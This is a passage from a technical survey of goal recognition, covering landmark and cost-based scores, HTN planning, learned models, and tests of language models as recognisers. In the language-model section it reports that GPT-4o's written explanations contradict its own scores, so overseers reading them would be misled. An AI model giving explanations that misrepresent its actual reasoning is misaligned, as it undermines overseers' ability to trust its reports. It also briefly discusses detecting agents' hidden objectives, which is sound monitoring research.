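The achieved weights add up to 3.67 out of 6.33, so the uniqueness score is 0.58. The goal completion score is 0.67, the average of the shares for the four subgoals, which are 1/1 for "R clear", 3/3 for "E on D", and 1/3 each for "R on E" and "D on the table". The other two words score lower.

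| Word | Landmarks achieved | Goal completion | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 6 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| BED | 5 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| SAD | 5 of 11 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Both scores rank RED first, and RED is the true goal in the example. But the observed actions don't favour RED over BED, because both words need E on D. RED scores higher because R starts clear on the table while B starts underneath D. Given the same two actions from an agent spelling BED, the recogniser would still return RED.

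SAD should not rank above BED either, because an agent spelling SAD would waste two steps by putting E on D. Landmark scores don't reflect the wasted steps because they only count progress. With β = 1, the 2010 cost-based formula gives SAD a likelihood of 0.12. It gives RED and BED a likelihood of 1 each, because every plan for either word contains both actions.

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi prove that the goal-completion score never falls as more actions are observed. So if an agent nearly finishes one task and then switches to another, the abandoned task keeps its high score. They also prove that the true goal ranks first, possibly tied, if the recogniser receives the whole plan without errors and no candidate goal is part of another.

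Processing each new action takes very little computation, because the recogniser only compares the action's preconditions and effects with the landmark lists, which have 31 entries in total for the three words.

### How landmarks compare with a planner

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi compared their scores with the 2010 formula on 15 domains, with a limit of 20 minutes per problem. They also let the recogniser return every goal within a set margin of the top score. The table gives hit rates for three of the domains, with the spread in brackets.

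| Domain (candidate goals) | Actions seen | Goal completion, no margin | Goal completion, 10-point margin | 2010 formula | 2010 formula: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World (20) | 10% | 40% (1.05) | 59% (4.62) | 41% (11.41) | 1,271 |
| Blocks World (20) | 50% | 65% (1.09) | 86% (3.13) | 84% (7.24) | 1,284 |
| Blocks World (20) | 100% | 100% (1.09) | 100% (1.78) | 95% (8.66) | 1,305 |
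| Ferry (7.5) | 10% | 58% (1.26) | 86% (3.19) | 89% (2.08) | 252 |
| Ferry (7.5) | 50% | 95% (1.07) | 99% (1.50) | 67% (1.24) | 663 |
| Ferry (7.5) | 100% | 100% (1.00) | 100% (1.00) | 50% (1.29) | 1,015 |
| Intrusion (15) | 10% | 63% (1.14) | 96% (2.56) | 73% (3.66) | 6 |
| Intrusion (15) | 50% | 99% (1.01) | 100% (1.19) | 100% (1.02) | 6 |
| Intrusion (15) | 100% | 100% (1.00) | 100% (1.02) | 100% (1.00) | 7 |

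The landmark recogniser took at most about a quarter of a second on these problems, including the time to extract the landmarks. This is much faster than the planner-based method, but the hit rates are harder to compare. In Blocks World, the planner-based runs took longer than the time limit on average, so many probably never finished. At 10 per cent observability, they returned 11 of the 20 words and included the right one 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than picking 11 words at random. In the ferry domain, the planner-based hit rate fell as more actions became visible and the runs became longer. Ramírez and Geffner's own experiment, which allowed more time, had a hit rate of 100 per cent on its block problems.

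Landmark-based recognition also needs a fair number of visible actions. With a tenth of the actions visible in Blocks World, the fast approximation from Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 paper had a hit rate of 87 per cent and returned 7.8 words. The goal-completion score needed a 20-point margin to reach 86 per cent and then returned 8.9 words, though it was still about eight times faster.

A recogniser can also use landmarks to filter the list of goals before it calls the planner. In the ferry domain with every action visible, this filter cut the planner-based recogniser's time from 1,015 seconds to 46 and raised its hit rate from 50 to 100 per cent. In Blocks World with half of the actions visible, the filter lowered the hit rate from 84 to 52 per cent. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi note that it sometimes discards the true goal.

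### Distance from the current state

Landmarks are of little use in open space. On a grid without walls, a walker can go around any single cell between the start and the destination, so no cell along the way is a landmark. But distances are easy to compute there, and *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) uses them to simplify the 2010 formula.

Let s be the start, n the agent's current location and g a candidate destination. Masters and Sardina first replace the cost of the cheapest path that doesn't contain the observations with the optimal cost:

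Δ₁(g) = c(s, O, g) − c(s, g)

This is the rise in cost that the 2009 paper suggested as a weight. It equals the 2010 cost difference unless every optimal path to g contains the observations. If an optimal path does not contain them, it is also a lowest-cost path without them, so the two baselines have the same cost.

The next step removes the history. The cost c(s, O, g) consists of the cost from s through the observed locations to n, plus the cost from n to g. The part up to n is the same for every destination, so it can't affect the ranking. Without it, the score is:

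Δ₂(g) = c(n, g) − c(s, g)

A simple way to turn this into probabilities, with equal priors, is to make P(g) proportional to exp(−β Δ₂(g)).

Suppose a passenger enters an airport 200 metres from gate A and 300 metres from gate B, and a camera later sees them 120 metres from A and 180 metres from B. Then Δ₂ is −80 for A and −120 for B. With β = 0.05 per metre, B is about seven times as probable as A, even though the passenger is closer to A. A passenger heading for B could have taken this route without a detour, but one heading for A would walk at least 40 metres further than necessary. Stopping at a newsagent on the way wouldn't affect the comparison, because it would add the same distance for either gate.

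Masters and Sardina put Δ₂ into the 2010 formula, 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ)). This ranks the goals in the same order as Δ₁ does, but gives them different probabilities. If the plain exponential is used instead, Δ₁ and Δ₂ give the same probabilities, because the cost up to n cancels out in normalisation.

In tests on maps of connected rooms, where the agents followed suboptimal paths, the original formula took 14 to 35 seconds per problem on average. Both simplified versions usually took about 2.5 to 3 seconds. If the entrances and destinations are known in advance, the recogniser can also compute Δ₂ for every location beforehand and look it up when an agent appears.

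The simplified ranking can differ from the original when every optimal path to a goal contains the observations. In the grid example with the goals M, L and R, the 2010 cost difference after the agent's first step up is −2 for M and 0 for L and R, while Δ₁ is 0 for all three. Masters and Sardina consider the effect minimal because, in their version of the example, the original formula gave M a probability of 0.342 and the other two 0.329 each. But these figures correspond to a β of only about 0.04. With β = 1, M gets 0.47 and the others 0.27 each.

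They have a better argument in another example, where L has two shortest paths and R has 3,003. The original formula doesn't use these numbers, so it can't separate the two goals either. The simpler formula also works better for efficient agents. Δ₁ is never below 0, and it is 0 for the true goal when the agent follows an optimal path. The true goal of such an agent therefore always ranks first or ties for first, which the 2010 formula can't guarantee.

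The exceptional case never occurred in Masters and Sardina's randomly generated navigation problems. It is common in tasks with unavoidable steps, such as the original kitchen task, where every plan for making pasta includes filling the pot. But it changes the ranking only if the observed actions also fit an optimal plan for another goal.

In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina (2019) show that Δ₁ works for general planning tasks with the same exception. They limit their claim about Δ₂ to navigation, where seeing the agent's location reveals the whole state. An observer that has seen every action in the kitchen can also work out the current state and do the same subtraction. After the cook has filled the pot, heated it and boiled an egg, Δ₂ is 10 − 19 = −9 for pasta and 0 − 16 = −16 for the egg. An observer that misses an action may calculate the costs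 from the wrong state.

Unlike a landmark score, Δ₂ can rise again when the agent moves away from a goal. But it does not depend on how the agent reached its current state, so a passenger who walks almost to gate A and back to the entrance gets the same scores as one who has just arrived.

### Linear programming and continuous motion

*An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi, Miotto and colleagues, 2020) still compares costs but estimates them with linear programming, a method for minimising a total under linear constraints. Each action has a variable for the number of times a plan uses it. The constraints describe what every valid plan must do, such as boil the water at least once. Minimising the total cost quickly gives a lower bound on the optimal cost without working out the order of the actions.

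The recogniser then requires the plan to use each observed action at least as often as the agent did, and solves the problem again. The goal whose estimate rises least ranks first. If every action costs 1 and the cook fills the pot and boils an egg, the estimate stays at 3 for the egg and rises from 3 to 4 for pasta.

Meneguzzi and colleagues also replace the fixed margin with one that depends on how much the recogniser has probably missed. If h is the lowest estimate that takes the observations into account and |O| is the number of observed actions, the ratio is:

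U = 1 + (h − |O|) / h

In the simplest version of the method, the recogniser keeps every goal whose estimate is at most U times h. With h = 10, the limit is 18 after two observed actions (U = 1.8) and 11 after nine. Given the complete plan, the recogniser always keeps the true goal. Meneguzzi and colleagues report a higher hit rate and a lower spread, on average, than earlier methods.

The 2010 formula has a different problem in continuous space, where robots and pedestrians move. *Plan Recognition in Continuous Domains* (Kaminka, Vered and Agmon, 2018) points out that a path counts as not containing the observations even if it differs only slightly from the observed one. Requiring the planner to avoid the observations therefore excludes almost no paths. Dividing the space into a grid doesn't fully solve the problem, because for any cell size there are cases where the exact path distinguishes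 two goals but the grid cells don't.

Kaminka and colleagues instead divide the optimal cost by the cost of the best plan that fits the observations. A 20-metre detour lowers this ratio to 0.83 on a 100-metre trip but only to 0.98 on a 1,000-metre trip, although the difference is 20 metres in both.

Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, had already developed a method for recognising goals while the agent is moving, and tested it on 3D navigation and a team of robots. According to Masters and Sardina, the method saves time by storing the cost of the path so far instead of recalculating it, and by dropping a goal if the agent turns away from it by more than a set angle. Dropping goals this way could discard the true one when the agent has to turn to get around an obstacle. The method still has to keep track of the path so far because ranking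 goals by the ratio depends on that path, whereas ranking them by the cost difference does not.

### Different plans for the same goal

After their five-plan illustration with lettered blocks, Abdelwahed and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the problems from Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 test set, again with a landmark recogniser. For each problem, they generated five plans for the true goal and hid a random selection of the actions in each. This gave five versions of the problem, and their Version Coverage Score is the share of these that the recogniser solves. They counted the recogniser as successful on a goal only if its score reached a chosen threshold.

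The table gives the positive predictive value, which is another name for precision, in per cent.

| Actions seen | Threshold 0 | At least 1 of 5 plans | At least 3 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 57 | 31 | 13 |
| 30% | 85 | 78 | 61 | 35 |
| 50% | 91 | 90 | 80 | 54 |
| 70% | 95 | 95 | 90 | 77 |
| 100% | 95 | 95 | 95 | 93 |

With half of the actions visible, the value falls from 91 at a threshold of 0 to 54 when the recogniser must succeed on all five plans. With a tenth visible, it falls from 81 to 13. A recogniser meets a threshold of 0 even if it succeeds on none of the plans, so the column for one plan out of five is a more useful starting point. The falls from there are still large, from 90 to 54 with half of the actions visible and from 57 to 13 with a tenth.

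This matters for earlier benchmark scores because the plans in those test sets all came from similar heuristic-search planners. A hit rate of 90 per cent on such a test set measures how well a recogniser handles the plans these planners tend to produce, and the rate could be different for an agent that plans in another way.

The results don't prove that the choice of plan causes the whole fall, however. Some of the fall is expected, as Abdelwahed and colleagues acknowledge, because a recogniser that solves each version 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, solves all five only 59 per cent of the time. The five versions also differ in which actions are hidden. When every action is visible, the value falls only from 95 to 93, so different plans have little effect by themselves. To separate the two effects, the experiment would also need to hide different actions from the same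 plan.

Abdelwahed and colleagues also cite the recogniser's accuracy on the old test set, which was 85 per cent with a tenth of the actions visible and 95 per cent with half. But their accuracy measure counts every wrong goal the recogniser rejects as a correct answer. With 20 candidates, a recogniser whose only answer is a wrong goal still scores 90 per cent.

The tests covered only the landmark recogniser, so the size of the effect on other methods is unknown. If the costs are exact and no observations are false, Δ₁ ranks the true goal first, or tied for first, whichever optimal plan the agent follows. This guarantee does not hold if the agent's plan is suboptimal or if the recogniser has to estimate the costs.

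## What the recogniser must know about the domain

So far, every cost and landmark has come from a handwritten domain model that the recogniser treats as complete and correct. That is reasonable for a kitchen with four actions. In a larger domain, the modeller may know the standard procedures better than the effects of single actions, may be unsure of some effects, or may have no model, only recordings of how agents behaved.

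### Goals as tasks with methods

A hierarchical task network, or HTN, is a planning model that contains procedures as well as actions. Some of its tasks are ordinary actions with preconditions and effects. Others, such as "make pasta", are compound tasks, which an agent can't carry out directly. For each compound task, the model lists one or more methods, which are ways to break it into smaller tasks. For example, the only method for "make pasta" might be to get boiling water and then boil the pasta, and the only method for "get boiling water" might be to fill the pot and heat it. An HTN planner applies methods until only actions are left and checks that the agent can carry them out in order.

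A hierarchical task network (HTN) model resembles a plan library, but the planner also tracks preconditions and effects, and a method for breaking down a task can include that same task. *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of travelling from A to C. The agent can drive directly if there is a road, or it can first travel to B and then drive to C. Repeated use of the second method covers journeys of any length. HTN models can also express rules that STRIPS can't, such as a requirement that one action occur exactly as often as another.

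In this approach, a candidate goal is one or more compound tasks, such as making pasta and making a sauce. A goal explains the observations if the planner can fully break down its tasks into a plan that starts with the observed actions, or that contains them in order if the recogniser may have missed some actions.

One planner run covers the whole list of goals. Höller and colleagues add a new top-level task with one method for each candidate goal, so the planner first chooses which goal to assume. They then force the observations into the plan with marked copies of the observed actions, much as Ramírez and Geffner did in 2009, and a dummy action at the end of the plan requires the last marker. An HTN planner can only use an action where a method calls for it, so they also change the methods to let the planner choose between the original action and a marked copy wherever an action appears.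 The finished plan contains both the assumed goal and a prediction of the agent's remaining steps.

The recogniser returns a single goal and doesn't rank the others. If the cook has filled and heated the pot, egg and pasta fit equally well, but the planner will tend to return the egg because its plan is shorter. The method for hierarchical goals by Zhang, Ip and colleagues instead assigns probabilities to the possible goals.

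Höller and colleagues took 100 plans from each of two domains, Monroe and Kitchen, and ran the recogniser after every action. Monroe is a disaster-management domain with 10 kinds of goal, such as clearing a road, and nearly 2,000 specific goals once the people and places are filled in. In Kitchen, a meal consists of a main dish with an optional starter and dessert, which gives more than 1,000 combinations. To avoid bias, they generated the Kitchen plans with a different type of planner from the one used for recognition.

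In Monroe, the recogniser identified the kind of goal after a few actions but often got the details wrong. Much of the error came from one kind of goal, providing a person with temporary heat. The plan is to supply electricity to the person's location and turn on the heating there, so the person does not appear in any of its actions. If two people are at that location, no recogniser can tell which of them the agent is helping. The model works well for planning, its intended purpose. The Kitchen domain is also ambiguous, because a cook who has finished a starter and a main dish may or may not go on to make a dessert.

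The planner solved 84 per cent of the Monroe problems and 99 per cent of the Kitchen problems within 10 minutes when every action was visible. When Höller and colleagues removed a fifth of the observed actions at random, these shares fell to 61 and 85 per cent, even though the planner had 15 minutes for each Monroe problem. The recognition rates for Monroe cover only the problems the planner solved, so they overstate how often a user would get the right answer. More time would help only up to a point, because recognition with unrestricted HTN models is undecidable, so no algorithm is guaranteed to reach an answer in every case.

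The approach assumes that the agent follows the listed methods, not that it chooses the lowest-cost plan. This is a problem when the agent does something else. Suppose the cook opens a window while the water heats. No method for pasta or eggs includes opening a window, and the planner can't add actions from outside the hierarchy, so it finds no solution for either goal. Allowing for missed observations doesn't help, because opening the window is an extra action, not a missing one. The 2010 cost-based formula can still compare the goals, because opening the window adds the same cost to both.

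Likewise, a STRIPS model of the electric kettle needs only the three kettle actions, but for an HTN model someone also has to write a method that uses them. Höller and colleagues mention preliminary work by Cardona-Rivera and Young that treats the hierarchy as advice a plan may depart from, but such models can express no more than STRIPS.

### Actions with uncertain effects

A modeller may know which actions exist without knowing exactly how they work. Turning on a gas burner, for example, may or may not require pressing a spark button. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2018) lets the modeller list pressing the button as a possible precondition, and treats uncertain effects the same way. Each possible precondition or effect is either part of the action or not, so K of them produce 2^K complete models. The agent acts according to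 one of these models, and the recogniser doesn't know which.

The number of possible models grows quickly as more preconditions and effects are uncertain. Pereira's Blocks World test problems have about 42 possible models on average when a fifth of the preconditions and effects are uncertain, and about 3.2 million when four-fifths are. Planning with such models is also slow. Pereira reports that a planner designed for them took about 300 seconds to find one 25-step plan in a domain with only five uncertain items.

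Pereira and Meneguzzi therefore use landmarks, which they extract from an optimistic version of the model. In this version, the agent can ignore possible preconditions, every possible effect that would make a fact true occurs, and no fact becomes false. Optimism tends to reduce the number of landmarks. If the modeller thinks a microwave might boil water, then it does in the optimistic version, so heating the pot is no longer a necessary step in making pasta.

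To make up for this, the recogniser searches for more landmarks as it observes the agent's actions. For each fact that an observed action achieves, it tests whether a goal would be unreachable without that action. If so, the fact is an "overlooked" landmark, which the first search missed. A goal's score is the share of its landmarks of all kinds that the agent has achieved.

The table gives Pereira's results, averaged over his test domains and five levels of observability. F1 combines precision and hit rate, and a perfect recogniser scores 1. The last two columns show results for the ordinary goal-completion score, which ignores the uncertain parts of the model.

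| Share of the model that is uncertain | F1, with all landmarks | Goals returned | F1, uncertain parts ignored | Goals returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | 1.34 | 0.44 | 1.53 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 1.46 | 0.36 | 2.27 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 1.75 | 0.31 | 3.32 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 1.98 | 0.34 | 4.85 |

The adapted recogniser's F1 falls by only 0.10 as the uncertain share rises from 20 to 80 per cent. Part of its large lead over the ordinary score comes from overlooked landmarks rather than the list of uncertain items. Overlooked landmarks alone give an F1 of 0.71 at 20 per cent, and they would also help a recogniser with a complete model, since the usual extraction algorithm misses landmarks there too.

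Hit rates alone are misleading in these tests. In the grid domain with locked cells and half of the actions visible, Pereira and Meneguzzi found that the hit rate rose from 66.7 to 99.8 per cent as the uncertain share went from 20 to 80 per cent. But the number of goals the recogniser returned, out of 8.7 candidates on average, also rose from 1.11 to 3.99, so precision fell from about 60 to 25 per cent. So few landmarks were left that the recogniser could not tell many of the goals apart.

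The method also depends on the modeller knowing where the gaps are. Pereira and Meneguzzi created the incomplete models by marking some true preconditions and effects as merely possible and adding some false ones, so the true model was always among the 2^K possible models. They didn't remove whole actions, so their tests don't cover a model that leaves out the kettle altogether.

### Models learned from recordings

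If nobody can write down how the actions work, a recogniser can learn their effects from recordings. Pereira trained a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and the agent's control input, such as an acceleration. The training data for each domain were 20,000 to 50,000 recorded steps, which did not need to be labelled with the agent's goal.

The network contains no list of preconditions and effects, so the recogniser can't add markers to it or forbid certain actions. It can only enter a state and an input and receive a prediction. Pereira's more successful method uses these predictions to plan two routes to each goal, one directly from the start and one through the observed states. It then measures the distance between the routes, ε, and sets

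P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + ε).

If the two routes are identical, the likelihood is 1. If ε is 0.5, it is 0.67.

Pereira compared how well recognition works with the learned model and with the true one. In the first group of test domains, particles and vehicles move for 100 steps. In the second, an agent moves for 20 steps through a space that is slippery in the middle. The tests had four or five candidate goals on average. The figures are true-positive rates, or how often the true goal ranked first.

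| Domains | States seen | End of the observations: true model | Learned model | Average over all moments: true model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 5% | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 100 steps | 10% | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| 20 steps | 5% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 20 steps | 10% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 20 steps | 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 20 steps | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

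The learned model lowers final accuracy by about a quarter in the longer tasks. In the shorter ones, the loss disappears by the end if the recogniser sees enough states, although those results cover only 20 problems. A monitor that has to act before the agent finishes would still do worse with the learned model.

These losses occurred even though the networks predicted single steps very accurately, with a mean squared error of at most 0.00017. Pereira suggests that small errors build up along a route. If every predicted step is one centimetre off in the same direction, a 100-step route ends a metre off. Training penalises only the error in the next step, so a network can have a low training error and still produce poor routes.

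Pereira also adapted the cost difference to learned models by adding terms that reward routes near the observed states or away from them. On the longer tasks, this version's final true-positive rate was 0.30 or less even with the true model, while a random choice among five goals would score 0.20. This was probably because the planner stopped before it had found good enough routes. With ten times as many rounds of optimisation, the cost difference performed as well as the other method on a small set of problems. But these runs took about ten times as long, and the original runs already averaged more than 25 minutes per problem.

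### Recognisers that learn from examples

A neural network can also learn to recognise goals directly. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* describes GRNet, introduced by Chiari and colleagues in 2023, as treating recognition as classification. GRNet trains on plans from one domain, each labelled with its goal, and learns to predict the goal from some of the actions. Serina and colleagues extended the approach in 2025 so that the prediction updates after every new action. These networks are fast and accurate, but each new domain requires new training data. To train one to detect a hidden objective, an auditor would need recordings of agents already known to pursue it.

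Costs can help a network to generalise. Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza (2020), in *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition*, feed it the change in the remaining cost to each goal at every step:

c(previous state, g) − c(current state, g)

The value is positive when the agent has moved closer to g. Unlike Masters and Sardina's simplified score, the sequence of changes reflects the agent's route. For the passenger who walks almost to gate A and back to the entrance, the sequence includes the recent steps away from the gate, and the network learns from examples how much weight to give them. A version that needs less computation uses straight-line distances instead of the planner's costs.

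Duhamel and colleagues tested both versions on video recordings of pedestrians near a shop, with 391 paths for training, 98 for testing and five possible destinations. Both predicted the destination better than either Masters and Sardina's formula or a network that received only the pedestrians' positions. The pedestrians walked erratically and the map may have contained mistakes, so the formula's assumptions were probably wrong in more than one way.

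In a second experiment, artificial agents moved across maps from a computer game, and the networks were tested on maps that were not in their training data. When Duhamel and colleagues added random errors to the movement costs, the networks were more robust than the formula. The straight-line version doesn't use those costs, so the errors couldn't affect it.

According to the training settings Duhamel and colleagues give, the version with planner costs went through about 800,000 generated examples for maps of 16 × 16 cells. It did less well on maps of 64 × 64 cells, and they couldn't train it on still larger maps with the computers they had. The straight-line version needed only 10,000 examples and did best on the larger maps. Both experiments were about navigation, where wrong costs don't change which moves are possible, so they don't show how such a network would handle an action missing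 from the model.

Reinforcement learning can remove the need for labelled recordings. A learner tries actions in an environment and receives a reward for results that the trainer wants. Suppose a trainer rewards one learner for cooking pasta and another for cooking an egg. Each learns to estimate how useful every action is for its own goal, and a recogniser can then check whose estimates fit the observed actions better. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) gave this line of research its name.

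Such a scheme needs an environment for the learners to practise in, a reward for each candidate goal, and more training whenever a goal is added. A goal-conditioned learner reduces the extra training because it takes the goal as an input, so one learner can serve many goals. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) applies such learners to groups of agents.

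### Language models as recognisers

Large language models have already learned a lot about kitchens, deliveries and stacked blocks, so they might recognise goals without special training. Piamolini Gusmão and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on four standard benchmark domains. Besides Blocks World and the campus domain, they used Driverlog, in which drivers and trucks deliver packages, and Dock-Worker Robots, in which cranes and robots move containers.

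The prompt contained the full domain model in PDDL, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no worked examples. The test therefore shows whether a language model can recognise goals when given a domain model, not whether it can do so without one. The language model was asked to score each goal, with the scores adding up to 1, then list the goals with the highest score, and finally give an explanation.

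There were 429 problems at each level of partial observability and 163 with every action visible. More than half came from Blocks World. The table gives hit rates in per cent, with a landmark-based recogniser for comparison.

| Actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 44.3 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 59.4 | 68.5 | 37.1 | 31.9 | 7.0 |
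| 50% | 69.0 | 76.7 | 45.5 | 36.4 | 6.8 |
| 70% | 87.4 | 85.6 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 21.2 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 96.9 | 78.5 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, did much better than the commercial GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o. Qwen 3.5-9B, another small open model, often returned nothing.

At 10 per cent observability, GPT-OSS leads the landmark recogniser, but its spread is higher, with 4.9 goals returned on average against 1.3, and its precision is lower, at 27.6 per cent against 39.4. A landmark recogniser can also raise its hit rate by returning more goals. On Blocks World problems with a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-OSS had a hit rate of 63 per cent and returned 6.6 goals. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi's recogniser with a 10-point margin came within a few points of that hit rate on similar problems while returning fewer goals. With half of the actions visible, their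 recogniser was clearly better than GPT-OSS, which had a hit rate of 70 per cent and returned 3.5 goals.

GPT-4o made some use of new evidence, though far less than GPT-OSS did. Its spread, the number of goals it returned, fell from 4.1 to 1.8 as more actions became visible, and its precision roughly doubled, from 16 to 32 per cent. Piamolini Gusmão and colleagues conclude from its flat hit rate that it relies on general knowledge and fails to use new evidence. Its 100 per cent hit rate in the campus domain is also misleading when few actions are visible, because that domain has only two goals and, with a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-4o returned 1.9 of them on average. In Dock-Worker Robots, with every action visible, it returned 1.9 of 7.3 goals and included the true one in 25 per cent of cases, about what random picks would achieve.

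The explanations often contradict the scores. In one Blocks World problem, GPT-4o inferred that the goal must have T on H, A on W and R on the table. It then gave the maximum score to a goal with M on O and O on W, which contains none of these facts. In another problem, it noted that O had been put on R, which should favour the goals with O on R, but gave every goal the same score. An overseer who read only the explanations would misunderstand how the model ranked the goals.

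The other models made different mistakes. GPT-OSS usually counted how many facts of each goal were true after the observed actions, a method similar to the landmark scores, but it sometimes mistook an intermediate arrangement of blocks for the final one. GPT-5.4 reasoned more carefully about partial plans, but in one problem it got a ten-block tower completely wrong even though every action was visible.

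The prompt may have caused some of these errors, because it didn't specify that actions could be missing from the sequence. A model that treated the sequence as complete would find actions whose preconditions didn't hold. GPT-OSS once responded to this by giving all goals the same score, and Qwen once labelled the sequence impossible and stopped.

The prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation. Piamolini Gusmão and colleagues did this so that the explanation couldn't influence the scores, and they leave open whether the reverse order would improve the results. The order may not have affected all models equally. GPT-OSS produced between about 6,800 and 11,200 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900. GPT-OSS probably did a lot of reasoning before it gave any scores, which may explain much of its lead. Length alone was not enough,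 since Qwen produced even more text and did worst.

GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the experiments, and the results may not hold for newer ones. The test also kept the familiar names of actions and objects. Language models do much worse at planning tasks when researchers replace such names with meaningless ones, and Piamolini Gusmão and colleagues suggest the same check for goal recognition. The commercial models cost only one or two US cents per problem, so cost is a smaller obstacle. GPT-5.4 took about 16 seconds per problem and the landmark recogniser about three.

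A language model could instead write the PDDL model and leave the recognition to a planner or a landmark method. The scores would then follow from explicit rules that a person could check. But if the language model left out a precondition or an action, nothing in the file would show that it was missing.

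## Goals that look alike and goals missing from the list

A recogniser can fail in two ways, even with a perfect domain model and an honest agent that never wastes a step. Two goals may require the same first actions, so the agent's actions so far don't distinguish them. The true goal may also be missing from the list of candidates, in which case the recogniser will select one of the others.

### How long two goals can look the same

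Suppose a passenger enters an airport hall at (0, 0) and can move one cell up, down, left or right at a time. The left gate is at (−3, 4) and the right gate is at (3, 4). Each is seven steps away, four up and three sideways, in any order. If the passenger starts with four steps up, either gate could still be the goal. The fifth step has to be left or right, and it reveals which gate the passenger is heading for.

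Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, call the length of the longest shared opening the worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd:

wcd = the largest |π| such that π begins an optimal plan for G and an optimal plan for H, with G ≠ H

Here π is a sequence of actions, |π| is its length, and G and H are candidate goals. The hall has a wcd of 4. This value depends only on the hall and its gates, so an observer can compute it before anyone enters. A passenger may reveal their goal sooner, for example by turning right at once. If the passenger takes an optimal route and the observer sees every step, at most one candidate goal still fits once the number of steps exceeds the wcd.

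In the original kitchen, the wcd for pasta and egg is two actions out of three, because both plans begin with filling and heating the pot. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) instead measure the shared actions by their total cost, which here is 9 of the 16 minutes it takes to make the egg.

A planner can find the wcd without listing every optimal plan. In Keren and colleagues' method, two imaginary agents leave the same start for different goals and get a small discount on each action they take together until they first separate. The lowest-cost joint plan therefore keeps them together for as long as possible. With a discount of 0.1 per shared step, the two routes through the hall cost 13.6 instead of 14. The discount must be small enough that taking a detour to stay together never lowers the total cost. The planner repeats this for each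 pair of goals, so 20 candidate goals require 190 runs.

### Changing the environment

Goal recognition design is the search for changes to the environment that make agents reveal their goals sooner. A barrier between (0, 1) and (0, 2) lowers the hall's wcd from 4 to 1, because a passenger who has gone up once must now turn. Both gates are still seven steps away. A barrier one step earlier, at the entrance, lowers the wcd to 0.

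Keren and colleagues search for the set of actions whose removal lowers the wcd the most without worsening the best plan for any listed goal. If several sets do equally well, they choose the smallest. Trying every combination takes too long, but removing an action can lower the wcd only if it belongs to the two plans that currently share the longest opening. Their faster search therefore removes one action found in these plans, recomputes the wcd and repeats, abandoning any combination that worsens the best plan for a goal.

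With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, this search lowered the wcd in 47 per cent of problems on the grid with locked cells, 21 per cent on the open grid, 14 per cent in logistics and 9 per cent in block-words. More than a third of the block-words runs did not finish, so the search may have missed some reductions. Where it succeeded, the average reduction was more than three steps in the first three domains and one step in block-words.

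Sometimes there may be no action to remove. In the original kitchen, both dishes need boiling water and there is only one way to get it, so removing either shared action would make both dishes impossible. Other changes may still work. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2020), a survey, describes methods that impose an order on actions. If a rule required the cook to take the food out of the cupboard before filling the pot, the first action would reveal the dish. The rule would add no steps if the cook had to take the food out anyway.

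The observer can also intervene while the agent is acting, as in *Active Goal Recognition Design* (Gall, Ruml and Keren, 2021). In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), the observer chooses its own actions to gather information about the agent. This helps if the observer has missed something, but a better view can't distinguish two passengers while both are walking straight up.

### When agents have steps to spare

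*Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) lets each agent take up to a set number of steps more than an optimal plan needs. It proves that the wcd never falls as this number grows. In the hall, allowing two extra steps raises the wcd from 4 to 6, because the passenger can make a small detour on the way to (0, 4) and still reach either gate within nine steps.

The barrier at the entrance no longer helps, because the passenger can step right, go up and come back to the middle behind it. Keren and colleagues report that three barriers bring the wcd down to 0 in a similar hall. In this hall, the three barriers would block the way up from (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0). But the wcd is 0 only if passengers can't turn back. If they can, a passenger could step right, return to the entrance and only then choose a gate, so the wcd is 2.

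In the 2015 experiments, Keren and colleagues removed up to four actions per problem and gave agents four spare steps, except in logistics, where they removed up to two actions and gave two spare steps. The wcd fell in 35 to 87 per cent of problems, depending on the domain. These shares are not comparable with the earlier ones because the test problems were different and there was more room to reduce the wcd.

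All these changes reduce the agent's options. The open hall has 35 shortest routes to each gate. The barrier after the first step leaves 25, the barrier at the entrance leaves 15, and the three barriers together leave only 5. The rule that no goal may take more steps to reach also applies only to the listed goals. The walk to an unlisted café at (0, 4) grows from four steps to six with either single barrier and to eight with all three.

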